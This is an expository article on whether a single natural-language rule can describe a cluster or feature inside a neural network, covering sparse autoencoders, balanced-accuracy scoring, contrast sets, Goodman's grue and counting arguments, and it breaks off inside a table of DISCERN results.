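# Can a single natural-language rule describe a cluster inside a neural network?

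## How a cluster inside a model is turned into a sentence

Automated interpretability uses a language model to describe in ordinary words what happens inside another neural network. Researchers collect a group of inputs that the network represents similarly, show a sample to a language model, and ask it to state briefly what they have in common, such as "mentions a court ruling". They then test this description on inputs that weren't used to write it. If it picks out the group well, it becomes the group's label, and people can read it instead of the network's internal numbers to learn what the network does.

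The method is popular because a single model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons and millions of derived features, far more than people could inspect. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would cost $1,300 in calls to the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. This work assumes that each group has a sentence that fits it, but nothing in the way networks learn guarantees that.

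### Activations, features and clusters

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, that depends on the token and the text around it. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the list has 2,880 entries. Two inputs count as alike when their lists are close together, or when both score high on the same quantity computed from each list.

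The simplest such quantity is the output of a neuron, which Feldhus and Kopf (2025) define in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* as one intermediate dimension of a layer's feed-forward part. Neurons are awkward to label because many are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that re-expresses the activations. In the standard form, which *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out, the SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

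a = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̂ = W₂a + b₂,

where σ is a simple non-linear function, x̂ is an attempt to reconstruct x, and a has more entries than x. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises activity in a, so that only a few of the many entries are active on any one input. The hope is that each entry, or feature, then has one meaning, as with a feature that is active on text about dogs. The inputs that activate a feature form its cluster.

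Another method groups whole activation vectors, most often with k-means. K-means starts with K centre points, where K is chosen in advance, and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, ran k-means with K = 350 on activations of CodeBERT, a model for program code. One cluster held the functions abs, max, floor and pow, which are easy to label "mathematical operations". Another held public, private and protected, the keywords that control access to parts of a program. K-means also grouped variable names ending in the digit 1, such as tab1, sum1 and ans1. But 21 clusters fitted no category and were labelled "Unclear Behavioral Role". The categories were 43 semantic tags that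 the team had distilled from 1,724 raw labels, so a sentence outside that list might still have fitted some of these clusters.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) relied on people to label the clusters. The researchers grouped about 210,000 tokens of news text into 1,000 clusters by their final-layer activations in BERT, an earlier language model, using hierarchical clustering instead of k-means. Three annotators examined 279 of the clusters and judged 243 meaningful and 36 not. Some of the meaningful clusters were finer than grammatical categories. For example, decimal numbers used for percentages formed one cluster, and those used for sums of money formed a neighbouring one. Dalvi and colleagues think it plausible that the 36 others reflect relations between words that BERT learned but people cannot recognize.

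The clustering method affects whether a single sentence can describe a cluster. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) grouped sentences from gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning into 12 k-means clusters and compared these with independent annotations of what each sentence was doing. The normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones, was only 0.131 over 20,366 sentences. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise and left them unclustered. K-means assigns every input to a cluster, so its clusters can contain outliers that no description of the core would cover.

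The clusters depend as much on which vectors are clustered as on the algorithm. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, trained a small network to summarise the same model's activations while the model solved mathematics problems, then clustered the summaries. Many of the clusters corresponded to phases of work, such as restating the problem or checking a value. Clusters of the raw activations from the same layer mostly corresponded to individual words.

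### From fixed lists to written sentences

Early automatic labels were chosen from a fixed vocabulary, as in Network Dissection, a 2017 method for vision models described in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026). A neuron that responded to something outside the vocabulary could not be labelled correctly. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues moved to free sentences for language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron of GPT-2 XL. A simulator model then predicted each neuron's activations from its explanation, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached 0.8, according to Feldhus and Kopf. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same explanations more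 strictly, reading each as a claim that the neuron fires on all and only the inputs that fit, and reported high error rates even for the most confident ones. Researchers then turned from neurons to SAE features, and scoring moved towards yes-or-no questions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) scored each feature on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. Work such as *DECODE* (2026) keeps that design, with random guessing scoring 0.5, while *SAGE* (2025) replaces the single guess at an explanation with rounds of testing and revision.

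### The procedure

A rule here is a predicate, which is a statement in ordinary language that is true or false of any given input. The set of inputs it is true of is called its extension, and the aim is to find a predicate whose extension matches the cluster. Laboratories differ in the details, but a full version of the procedure runs as follows.

1. The researcher draws a sample of members from the cluster and a sample of non-members, called the contrast set, and puts part of each aside for testing.
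2. A language model, the proposer, reads the remaining examples and writes candidate rules. The researcher fixes the rule language, meaning the descriptions that the method allows. Often that is one short sentence.
3. A language model in the role of judge receives a rule and a held-out input, with no hint of whether the input belongs to the cluster, and answers whether the rule is true of it.
4. The researcher compares the answers with the actual memberships and computes the rule's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of members accepted and the share of non-members rejected. Chance is 50%.
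5. The rule with the highest score wins, and the researcher measures it once more on fresh inputs. The result is the best-rule accuracy.

The last step requires fresh inputs because the best of thirty candidates will have done well partly by luck on the inputs used to choose it.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is an example of current practice. It uses separate articles for writing and testing descriptions, with about 500,000 tokens for each. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write one-sentence descriptions and test the other's. The model writing a description sees up to ten of the feature's strongest examples and five from each quarter of its activation range. The examples span the range because *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that rules written from the strongest examples alone were more concise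 and specific but missed part of what the feature responds to. A test on the strongest examples alone would not have revealed this loss.

### A worked example

Suppose that a cluster contains news texts, and that the proposer suggests "mentions a court ruling". The judge applies this rule to 100 held-out members and to 100 non-members, many of which also deal with legal matters. The answers, invented for the example, are these:

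| | Judge: true | Judge: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Non-members | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The rule "mentions a court ruling" accepts 84% of the members and rejects 78% of the non-members, so its balanced accuracy is (84 + 78) / 2 = 81%. A narrower candidate, "reports a supreme court judgment", might accept 41% of members and 3% of non-members, which gives (41 + 97) / 2 = 69%. A broader one, "concerns the law", might accept 96% of members and 58% of non-members, which also gives (96 + 42) / 2 = 69%. "Mentions a court ruling" has the highest score of the three, so it is the one to use. The other two have the same score even though one rejects too many members and the other accepts too many non-members, so it helps to check the table as well as the score.

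With samples of this size, the score has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 86%, so a rival scoring 79% would not be clearly worse.

The averaging matters when the samples differ in size. With 100 members and 900 non-members, a rule that matches no inputs would be right for 90% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect how rare the cluster is. If 100 of 100,000 texts belong to it, the rule with 81% balanced accuracy accepts 84 members and about 22,000 non-members.

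### When the proposer sees only members

Many pipelines leave the contrast set out of step 2. Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library and the current standard according to *automating interpretability with agents 2*, shows a language model activating examples and asks for the pattern. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise supplies texts that strongly activate a feature and asks for one or two sentences on their common pattern. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) asks for two to six words on what a cluster's tokens have in common, though it also asks that specific labels be preferred to generic ones.

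Members of a cluster can share many features that have nothing to do with why the network groups them. Bouanani and colleagues show this in a vision model with a neuron for cartons. Cats often appear in cartons in photographs, so a proposer that gets only the images that activate the neuron most strongly may answer "cat". They therefore pair each of these images with a similar one that activates the neuron only weakly, and ask what the strong images contain that the weak ones lack. The answers then include "carton" and "cat in carton".

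A simplified calculation from the same paper shows why more members would not help. Let c be the direction for cartons in some embedding space, and f the direction for cats. The average of the strong images is roughly ᾱc + β̄f, where ᾱ and β̄ are the average amounts of carton and cat. The cat term stays as long as the photographs contain cats, however many are averaged. The contrast images supply an estimate of f alone, and subtracting it with a strength γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the cat term by 1 − γ. But a strong subtraction also removes whatever part of c overlaps with f, so some of the real concept can be lost if the contrast images resemble the members too closely.

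Labels for features in language models go wrong in similar ways. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a feature whose label on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, was about web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which responded to material on a single programming language, Dart. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that explanations tend to be too broad and recommends testing them against non-members that closely resemble the members.

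The contrast set affects the testing step just as strongly. If the 100 law-related non-members in the court example were replaced with random web pages, "concerns the law" might accept 4 of them and "mentions a court ruling" 1. The broad rule would then score (96 + 96) / 2 = 96% and the narrower rule, which won before, would score (84 + 99) / 2 = 91.5%, even though the cluster and the rules are unchanged. For this reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes both random negatives and harder ones, inputs where a closely related feature fires but the feature under study does not.

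### Predicates as functions

The judge's step treats an English sentence as something a computer can evaluate. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise by giving each predicate φ a denotation ⟦φ⟧, a function that returns 1 if φ is true of a text and 0 otherwise. For "discusses the U.S. Election", a question about whether Georgia is a swing state this year gets a 1, even if it doesn't contain the word "election". A language model computes the function by answering a yes-or-no question. The resulting zeros and ones can be used wherever statistics uses a binary variable, and in a plain-language account of the work, Zhong lists explaining a neuron as one of the applications.

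Finding a good predicate is harder than evaluating one, because gradient descent, the usual way of fitting a model, needs quantities that vary smoothly and so can't search over sentences directly. Zhong and colleagues represent every text x by an embedding e, a vector of length one from some neural network, and replace the unknown sentence with a vector v of the same kind. Gradient descent then adjusts v to fit the cluster, so that v · e is large for the texts the sentence should cover. To turn v back into words, a language model receives a sample of texts sorted by v · e and suggests predicates that explain which kinds of text come late in the list. The sample spans the whole range of v · e, so the model can compare texts with high and low values. The algorithm ranks the suggestions by the correlation between ⟦φ⟧ and v · e and keeps the best. In later rounds it drops the least useful predicate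 from the current set and searches for a replacement.

To check the search, Zhong and colleagues ran it on datasets whose categories people had already named, and compared the predicates it found with those names. They measured agreement by F1, which combines the share of the texts a rule accepts that belong to the category with the share of the category's texts that the rule accepts; 1 is perfect. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries on 14 topics, the closest match for "athlete" was "sports", with an F1 of 0.98. For "artist" it was "music", with 0.37. "Animal" and "plant" shared one match, "a specific species of plant or animal", at 0.65 and 0.68. Each of these two categories makes up 7% of the texts, so a rule that accepted all the animal and plant texts and nothing else would accept 14%. It would find every animal text, but only half the texts it accepted would be about animals, giving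 an F1 of 0.67, close to the reported scores. Its balanced accuracy for animals against the rest of the dataset would be 96%. A short, accurate predicate existed for each of these categories, but the search sometimes returned a related one instead.

In that test, people had written the names first. The clustering model of Zhong and colleagues also puts the description first, since it defines each cluster as a set of texts that satisfy a predicate and puts texts that fit none in a background cluster. Clusters inside a trained network, such as CodeBERT's 21 clusters of unclear role, exist before anyone looks for words to describe them. The procedure will still return a best rule for these, because some candidate always scores highest, but that rule may score only 58%. A score that low could come from a weak proposer, an unreliable judge, or a cluster that no short sentence describes.

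## What it means for one predicate to capture a cluster

Whether a predicate captures a cluster depends on the standard used. The weakest standard requires the predicate to be true of the cluster's members and false of non-members among the inputs the researcher already has. A stronger one requires this to hold for new inputs too. The strongest requires the predicate to name the property the model responds to, rather than one that is merely correlated with it.

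### From the sample to the cause

A rule can meet some of these demands and fail others, as one neuron in BERT shows. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched 164,246 Quora questions for those that most strongly activate neuron 221 of the final layer. Among them were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. "Asks what a song means" would separate these from a random draw of Quora questions. But in 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples opened with a date and concerned a football stadium, an air battle and a record contract. In a sample of novels, the top examples described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. The song rule fits the Quora sample but fails on other text, so it can't fully describe what the neuron responds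 to.

The same happened with other neurons. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from neurons and 27 of 33 sets from random directions in activation space, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences. Across four text collections, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of BERT's activation space, where each collection occupies its own region and nearby sentences tend to resemble each other. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different neighbourhood in each collection, and each neighbourhood has its own theme. The samples are small and cover only the strongest examples, but they show that a theme among top examples is weak evidence, since most random directions had one too.

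A wrong rule can also go undetected when the text comes from a single source. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a hypothetical neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". The original scoring method used ten texts, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. This method can detect the mistake only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. Otherwise, the explanation can get a perfect score.

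To fix this, the study generates test inputs from the explanation itself, so about half of them would contain "2001". It tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL whose explanations had all scored at least 0.8 under the original method. A language model listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation, and the researchers placed them in sentences. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron and checked whether those strings fit the explanation. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fit its explanation, and 50% of the strings that activated it matched the explanation. One neuron, with the explanation "the word 'most' and words related to comparison", fired on "most people" but not on "the most talented artist".

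*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) calls a rule too generic when it covers everything that activates the neuron and more, such as "bird" for a neuron that responds only to flying birds. It calls a rule too specific when it covers only part of what activates the neuron. A rule can also cover inputs that don't activate the neuron while missing others that do. In the GPT-2 XL test, the neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on a "Thursday" but did activate in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

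Some tests on new inputs miss one or both errors. To train its labelling model, *SAEExplainer* has a language model write several texts that fit a label and scores the label by the highest activation any of them produces. A text written for its label on the Dart feature reached 135.54, well above the recorded maximum of 80.589, which is good evidence that the label covers something the feature responds to. But because one strongly activating text is enough for a high score, the score can stay high even if most texts that fit the label leave the feature inactive, or if the feature also responds to triggers the label doesn't cover. The paper's final evaluation therefore uses further measures.

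Even if a rule matches a cluster perfectly on new inputs, it may not describe what the model responds to. Suppose that every report of a court ruling a researcher can find gives the names of the parties joined by "v.", and that no other text does. "Mentions a court ruling" and "contains the abbreviation v." then match the same texts, so the researcher can't find out which one describes the cluster by collecting more text. The researcher has to write texts that fit only one of the two rules, such as a report of a court ruling without the parties' names, or a football preview headed "Arsenal v. Chelsea".

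A separate question is whether the model uses the property. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests this by intervention. The researchers give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replace a neuron's value with the one it takes when the prompt contains 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They ran tests like this on numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, changing larger and larger groups of neurons. Groups chosen by their explanations altered the answers about as often as random groups did, except on numbers, where they altered them somewhat more often. Groups chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words altered the answers far more often than either. Changing a single neuron was not enough in any task. This result may reflect the limits of single neurons more than the limits of describing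 them in sentences, because a model can spread one concept over hundreds of neurons, and each may have a correct label but little effect alone.

### When a predicate counts as one

"Is about dogs or tax law" is one predicate, though most people would say that it names two subjects. If we coin the word "dogtaxic" to mean "about dogs or tax law", the description becomes a single word. We can do the same for any set of texts, however mixed, by defining "blick" to be true of exactly those texts. Without limits on which descriptions count, every cluster has a one-word description, so asking whether a cluster has one is pointless.

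The question is well defined only once we choose a rule language, meaning the set of rules we allow. The usual procedure already limits this set, because the judge has to apply the rule to a text without seeing any activations. A coined word therefore needs a definition, which has to count towards the rule's length. The limit on length then matters a good deal. The successful label that *SAEExplainer* gives the Dart feature is a single phrase of 30 words, which names the language, a library, a file, a class and two programming concepts. It counts as one rule if the rule language allows any single phrase, but not if the limit is ten words.

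English is also an awkward language for rules because a sentence often doesn't settle exactly what it covers. It is unclear whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which may or may not include all Italian food. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* raises these cases and suggests that a programming language might work better. In a pipeline that keeps English, the judge's interpretation settles them, so a rule covers a definite set only when paired with a particular judge.

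### Grue

One might hope to exclude contrived predicates by their form. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument that this can't be done. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets it out, he picks a future time t and defines a new predicate:

x is grue if x is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue.

Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two generalizations differ for emeralds first examined after t, which are grue only if they are blue.

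Any rule for a cluster has rivals that fit the sample equally well but differ on other texts. For example, the predicate "is in our sample and mentions a court ruling, or is outside it and contains a recipe" scores exactly as well on the sample as "mentions a court ruling". Testing on held-out texts would show that it is wrong, but one can always construct another rival that also agrees on those texts and fails on texts not yet tested.

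Goodman uses a companion predicate, "bleen", which swaps the two colours, to answer the objection that "grue" is a compound of two colours and a date while "green" is simple. In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", a thing is green if it is examined before t and grue, or is not examined before t and bleen. "Green" is then the compound that mentions a date. The two sets of definitions mirror each other exactly, so nothing in their grammar or meaning favours "green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* quotes Goodman as saying that regularities can be found anywhere. He thought that what separates "green" from "grue" is entrenchment. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in none.

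A proposer that learned from human text will presumably favour entrenched predicates too. This usually helps, since people have to be able to use the result. But a network's basic quantities are its activations, which need not correspond to basic English words. A distinction that the network represents with one number could require a long compound in English, just as "green" does in the grue language.

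### Formula length and difficulty

One can measure how complex a predicate is by choosing a few basic features and counting how many times the shortest equivalent formula mentions them. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins laid the groundwork for this measure in 1961, with experiments in which people learned to divide eight objects into two groups of four. The objects had three features with two values each. Middlesex University's *Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins* gives the example of big or small, black or white, and triangle or square. Every such division belongs to one of six types, if one ignores which feature plays which role.

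In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman linked the difficulty of these types to their Boolean complexity, which is the number of literals in the shortest equivalent formula that uses only AND, OR and NOT. A literal is one mention of a feature or its negation. "Black and square, or black and not square" has four literals, but it is equivalent to "black", so its complexity is 1. The table gives one example of each type.

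| Type | The four members | Feldman's length | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black shapes | 1 | Easiest |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 4 | Second easiest |
| III | Big black shapes and small squares | 6 | About equal to IV and V |
| IV | Shapes with at least two of: black, square, big | 6 | About equal to III and V |
| V | Black shapes, but with the small white triangle instead of the small black one | 6 | About equal to III and IV |
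| VI | Shapes with an odd number of: black, square, big | 10 | Hardest |

The published lengths match the order of difficulty exactly, but Feldman found them with approximate methods, and two of them can be shortened. "Big and black, or small and square" covers type III in four literals, and "black and (square or big), or square and big" covers type IV in five. Type III then ties with type II, although people found type II easier. The easiest type still has the shortest formula and the hardest type the longest, but the overall match is looser than with the published lengths.

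Feldman's experiments covered 41 types of concept with three or four features. People saw pictures of "amoebas" that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. They viewed all the examples and non-examples of a species on one screen for a set time, then sorted the amoebas one by one. Their accuracy fell as the formulas grew longer, and it was also lower when the larger group was labelled as the examples. Together the two factors explained about half of the variance. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, interpreted the result as a measure of how natural a concept is, and asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean concepts. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that a related measure, description length, accounted well for how people learned both regular and highly irregular categories in two dimensions.

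On this measure, "about dogs and tax law" and "about dogs or tax law" are equally complex, with two literals each, but people tend to find OR harder to learn. Feldman's explanation is that people do better when the cases that fit the rule are the smaller group. Of the four possible combinations of two features, one fits AND and three fit OR.

The lengths also depend on which connectives and features the language has. If it had a connective for "an odd number of", type VI would need three literals instead of ten. In a later experiment with features that people can't easily attend to separately, type II became harder than types III, IV and V. So a formula that is short in the researcher's features can still be hard for the learner.

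Language models have a similar bias toward short formulas. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) gave models labelled examples of an unknown concept and found that lower Boolean complexity correlated strongly with success. A proposer also works from labelled examples, so it may miss a longer rule that the rule language allows.

### Counting the descriptions

If the rule language is fixed, we can compare the number of possible rules with the number of possible clusters. Suppose that a rule is any string of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000²⁰ such strings, or about 2³¹². This overstates the number of distinct rules, since most of the strings are gibberish and many of the rest mean the same thing. A collection of 1,000 texts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. If a fixed judge decides which texts fit each rule, each string matches at most one subset exactly,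 so at most about one subset in 2⁶⁸⁸ has a rule that fits it exactly.

Nobody expects an exact fit, so the count should allow some errors. A rule has 90% plain accuracy for a subset if it misclassifies at most 100 of the 1,000 texts. The number of subsets within 100 errors of a given extension is

C(1000, 0) + C(1000, 1) + … + C(1000, 100) ≤ 2^(1000 · H(0.1)),

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose the k misclassified texts and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Since H(0.1) is about 0.469, each string covers at most about 2⁴⁶⁹ subsets. Multiplying by the number of strings gives the totals below.

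| Plain accuracy required | Subsets covered by one string, at most | Subsets covered by all strings, at most | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2³¹² | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 90% | 2⁴⁶⁹ | 2⁷⁸¹ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 80% | 2⁷²² | 2¹⁰³⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |

At 90%, almost every subset still lacks a description. At 80%, the total exceeds the number of subsets, so the calculation no longer rules anything out. Most subsets could still lack a description if the strings' extensions overlap heavily.

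The accuracy levels that the calculation can rule out depend on the number of texts. With 1,200 texts, it again shows that almost no subset has a 20-word description with 80% accuracy. With 10,000 texts, almost none has one with even 61%. Longer texts or a better proposer wouldn't change this, because there are too few 20-word strings to describe more than a small fraction of the subsets that accurately.

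The calculation uses plain accuracy because it treats all texts alike. For most subsets this hardly differs from balanced accuracy, since more than 99% of the subsets of 1,000 texts have between 450 and 550 members. But real clusters are often much smaller than half the collection. There are only about 2²⁸² ways to choose 50 texts out of 1,000, which is fewer than the number of strings, so the count doesn't rule out an exact description for every cluster of that size. There are about 2²⁸⁵⁸ ways to choose 500 texts out of 10,000, which again exceeds the number of strings, so most of those groups have no exact description.

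### Infinitely many properties

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, make a similar argument without limiting the length of descriptions. They represent the model's internal state at one point as a list of activations z = (z₁, …, zₘ), and write Z for the set of all possible states. A property is any subset of Z. Descriptions are finite strings of symbols, which may include mathematics and computer code as well as ordinary words. All finite strings can be listed in a sequence, so these descriptions cover at most countably many properties, no more than there are whole numbers.

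If activations can be any real numbers, Z is infinite, and Cantor's theorem implies that it has uncountably many subsets. Suppose the sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … contained every property, and pick distinct states s₁, s₂, s₃, …. Form the set that contains sₖ exactly when Pₖ does not. This set differs from each Pₖ on sₖ, so it is missing from the sequence. Some properties of the internal states therefore have no finite description in any language.

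Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have some finite number N of states and 2ᴺ properties. Every property can therefore be described by listing its states, but the list may be far too long for anyone to write or read. Pierucci and colleagues accept that for actual machines the gap is one of length and complexity. Their finite version is therefore the same comparison as the one with 1,000 texts.

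No cluster that a researcher finds can fall into the infinite gap, because the model's weights are a finite file and the clustering method is a finite program. The phrase "the inputs that this program puts in cluster 17 of this model" describes the cluster exactly, but it doesn't tell the reader what the cluster means. Pierucci and colleagues themselves distinguish designation, which identifies the internal structure under study, for example by its coordinates, from interpretation, which explains what that structure distinguishes in human concepts. A rule for a cluster is meant to interpret it, so the argument from infinity is less relevant here than the count of short strings.

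### Whether trained models form such clusters

Both arguments concern arbitrary subsets, which training is unlikely to produce. Pierucci and colleagues likewise regard most ways of dividing up a model's states as arbitrary cuts or noise. They count something as a representation only if it tracks a regularity across contexts and plays a reproducible part in the computation. They also expect these representations to overlap heavily with human categories, because language models learn mainly from human writing and are then trained further on people's instructions and preferences.

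The objection gets stronger when one counts only the groups that a particular model can produce. If a researcher ranks 1,000 texts by the activation of one feature and takes all texts above some threshold, there are at most 1,001 possible groups. The 1.5 million GPT-2 features that EleutherAI considered labelling would therefore yield at most about 1.5 billion groups, which is fewer than 2³¹. With 2³¹² strings available, there is no shortage of descriptions for these groups. There could still be some groups that no string describes, but one can't show this by counting.

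The preference for simple concepts gives the objection only limited support. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* measured what trained models infer from examples in a prompt. The features a network learns during training may depend on other factors, such as which distinctions help it predict the next token.

A group can lack a common property without being arbitrary. Goodman raised this problem against Rudolf Carnap's 1928 attempt to recover qualities such as colours by grouping experiences that resemble each other in some respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with coloured bars. One is green and black, another black and red, and a third green and red. Any two of them share a colour, so they form a group by resemblance, but no colour occurs in all three. A rule language that can name only one colour at a time cannot describe this group,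 but one that can count colours can, because these are the only two-coloured bars in the example.

Clusters without a short description are therefore possible, but whether trained models have them is an empirical question. Pierucci and colleagues point to theorems showing that neural networks can approximate very broad classes of functions, whether or not those functions make sense to people. The theorems don't establish which of these functions networks learn in training. Pierucci and colleagues call distinctions without an adequate human concept xeno-representations and propose to look for them.

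Existing results can't settle this question, because many methods look in the model for a property that a person has already named. When they succeed, we learn that the model contains familiar categories, but little about what else it contains. The 21 unlabelled clusters in CodeBERT are only weak evidence that some clusters can't be described by a single rule, because labels could only come from a fixed list.

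## Conjunctions and exceptions

One short sentence can describe a cluster that contains only legal texts in French, or only those that are not contracts. By Feldman's count of literals, "is a legal text in French" has a length of two and "is a legal text in French but not a contract" has a length of three. Researchers have also described some neurons in vision models with rules that use AND NOT. When the procedure returns a poor rule for a cluster like this, the reason is usually that the proposer missed a condition and the test did not reveal the gap, and rarely that the rule is hard to express in language.

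### Which condition gets named

Take the cluster of French legal texts, and assume that the judge makes no mistakes. The rule "is legal text" accepts every member, so its balanced accuracy depends only on q, the share of the contrast set that is legal text:

balanced accuracy = (1 + (1 − q)) / 2 = 1 − q/2.

The rule scores 99% if 2% of the contrast set is legal text, but only 75% if half of it is. The table compares three rules on four invented contrast sets.

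| Contrast set | "Is legal text" | "Is in French" | "Is a legal text in French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web pages, 2% legal and 4% French | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Half legal texts, none of the pages French | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Half French texts, none of the pages legal | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Half legal texts in other languages, half French texts on other subjects | 75% | 75% | 100% |

A proposer will tend to describe the members as French if it compares them with German and English legal texts, and as legal texts if it compares them with French recipes. In the second and third rows, a rule that leaves out one of the two conditions gets a perfect score.

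With random web pages, the full rule scores only one percentage point higher than "is legal text", which is too little to rely on. If a sample of 100 such pages contains no legal text, the two rules tie, and the chance of that is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Real judges also make mistakes, and a longer rule gives them more chances to. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of the members under the full rule, that rule scores 98.5%, which is lower than the incomplete rule's score.

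The missing condition can still matter a great deal when the cluster is rare. If 100 of 100,000 web pages belong to the cluster and 2% of the others are legal texts, 95% of the pages that the rule "is legal text" accepts are outside the cluster. In a real case, the Dart feature, *SAEExplainer* found the missing condition without changing the feature or the rule language.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a non-member that resembles the members so closely that an incomplete rule would wrongly accept it. The most useful ones meet all of a rule's conditions but one. For "is a legal text in French", these are legal texts in other languages and French texts on other subjects. The researcher must first run them through the model to check that they fall outside the cluster. If German legal texts belong to it, then being in French is not a condition of membership. Reporting the rejection rate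 for each group separately also helps, because a large group of easy non-members can hide a failure on a small group of hard ones.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a milder form of matching in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They studied 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 168,964 single tokens. To describe a set of tokens, they showed a language model 30 tokens from the set and 30 from outside it, and asked for a rule of at most 20 words. The outside tokens matched the inside ones in length, frequency and whether they were English words, so a rule such as "short, common words" could not score well.

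Some rules were still too broad. One feature fired on most tokens that begin with b, but also on getBean and listBox. Its rule had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Part of that drop may come from the different proportions of members and non-members. A rule that accepts 95% of members and 5% of non-members has an F1 of 0.95 when the two groups are equally large, but 0.64 when there are 20 non-members for every member. The low F1 is still informative because it reflects how many of the tokens a reader would pick using the rule are wrong.

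### Refining a rule with DISCERN

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) repeats the comparison with non-members in a loop. To describe the systematic errors of text classifiers, it groups validation texts by their sentence embeddings and keeps the groups on which the classifier does worse than it does overall. The clusters are therefore formed from a separate model's embeddings, not from the classifier's own activations.

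One language model, the explainer (GPT-3.5), wrote a predicate for each group. A second, the evaluator (Mixtral-8x7B), checked which texts inside and outside the group satisfied it. The explainer then used the results to revise the predicate. The loop stopped when the predicate fitted more than 80% of the group and less than 20% of the texts outside it, or after five rounds. Menon and Srivastava used different models so that the evaluator would be less likely to confirm the explainer's predicate.

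The stopping rule, like the score, depends on the contrast set. The predicate "is legal text" would fit all the French legal texts and only 2% of a contrast set of random web pages, so the loop would accept it at once. If half of the contrast texts were legal, the predicate would fit those too, and the explainer would have to revise it.

Menon and Srivastava tested the descriptions by having a language model write new training examples from them, then retraining the classifier. The table gives the accuracy of DistilBERT, a small classifier, before retraining and after adding 1,000 examples written in three different ways.

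| Source of the added examples | TREC (types of question) | AG News (news topics) | COVID tweets (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Texts from the group, no description | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| First description | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
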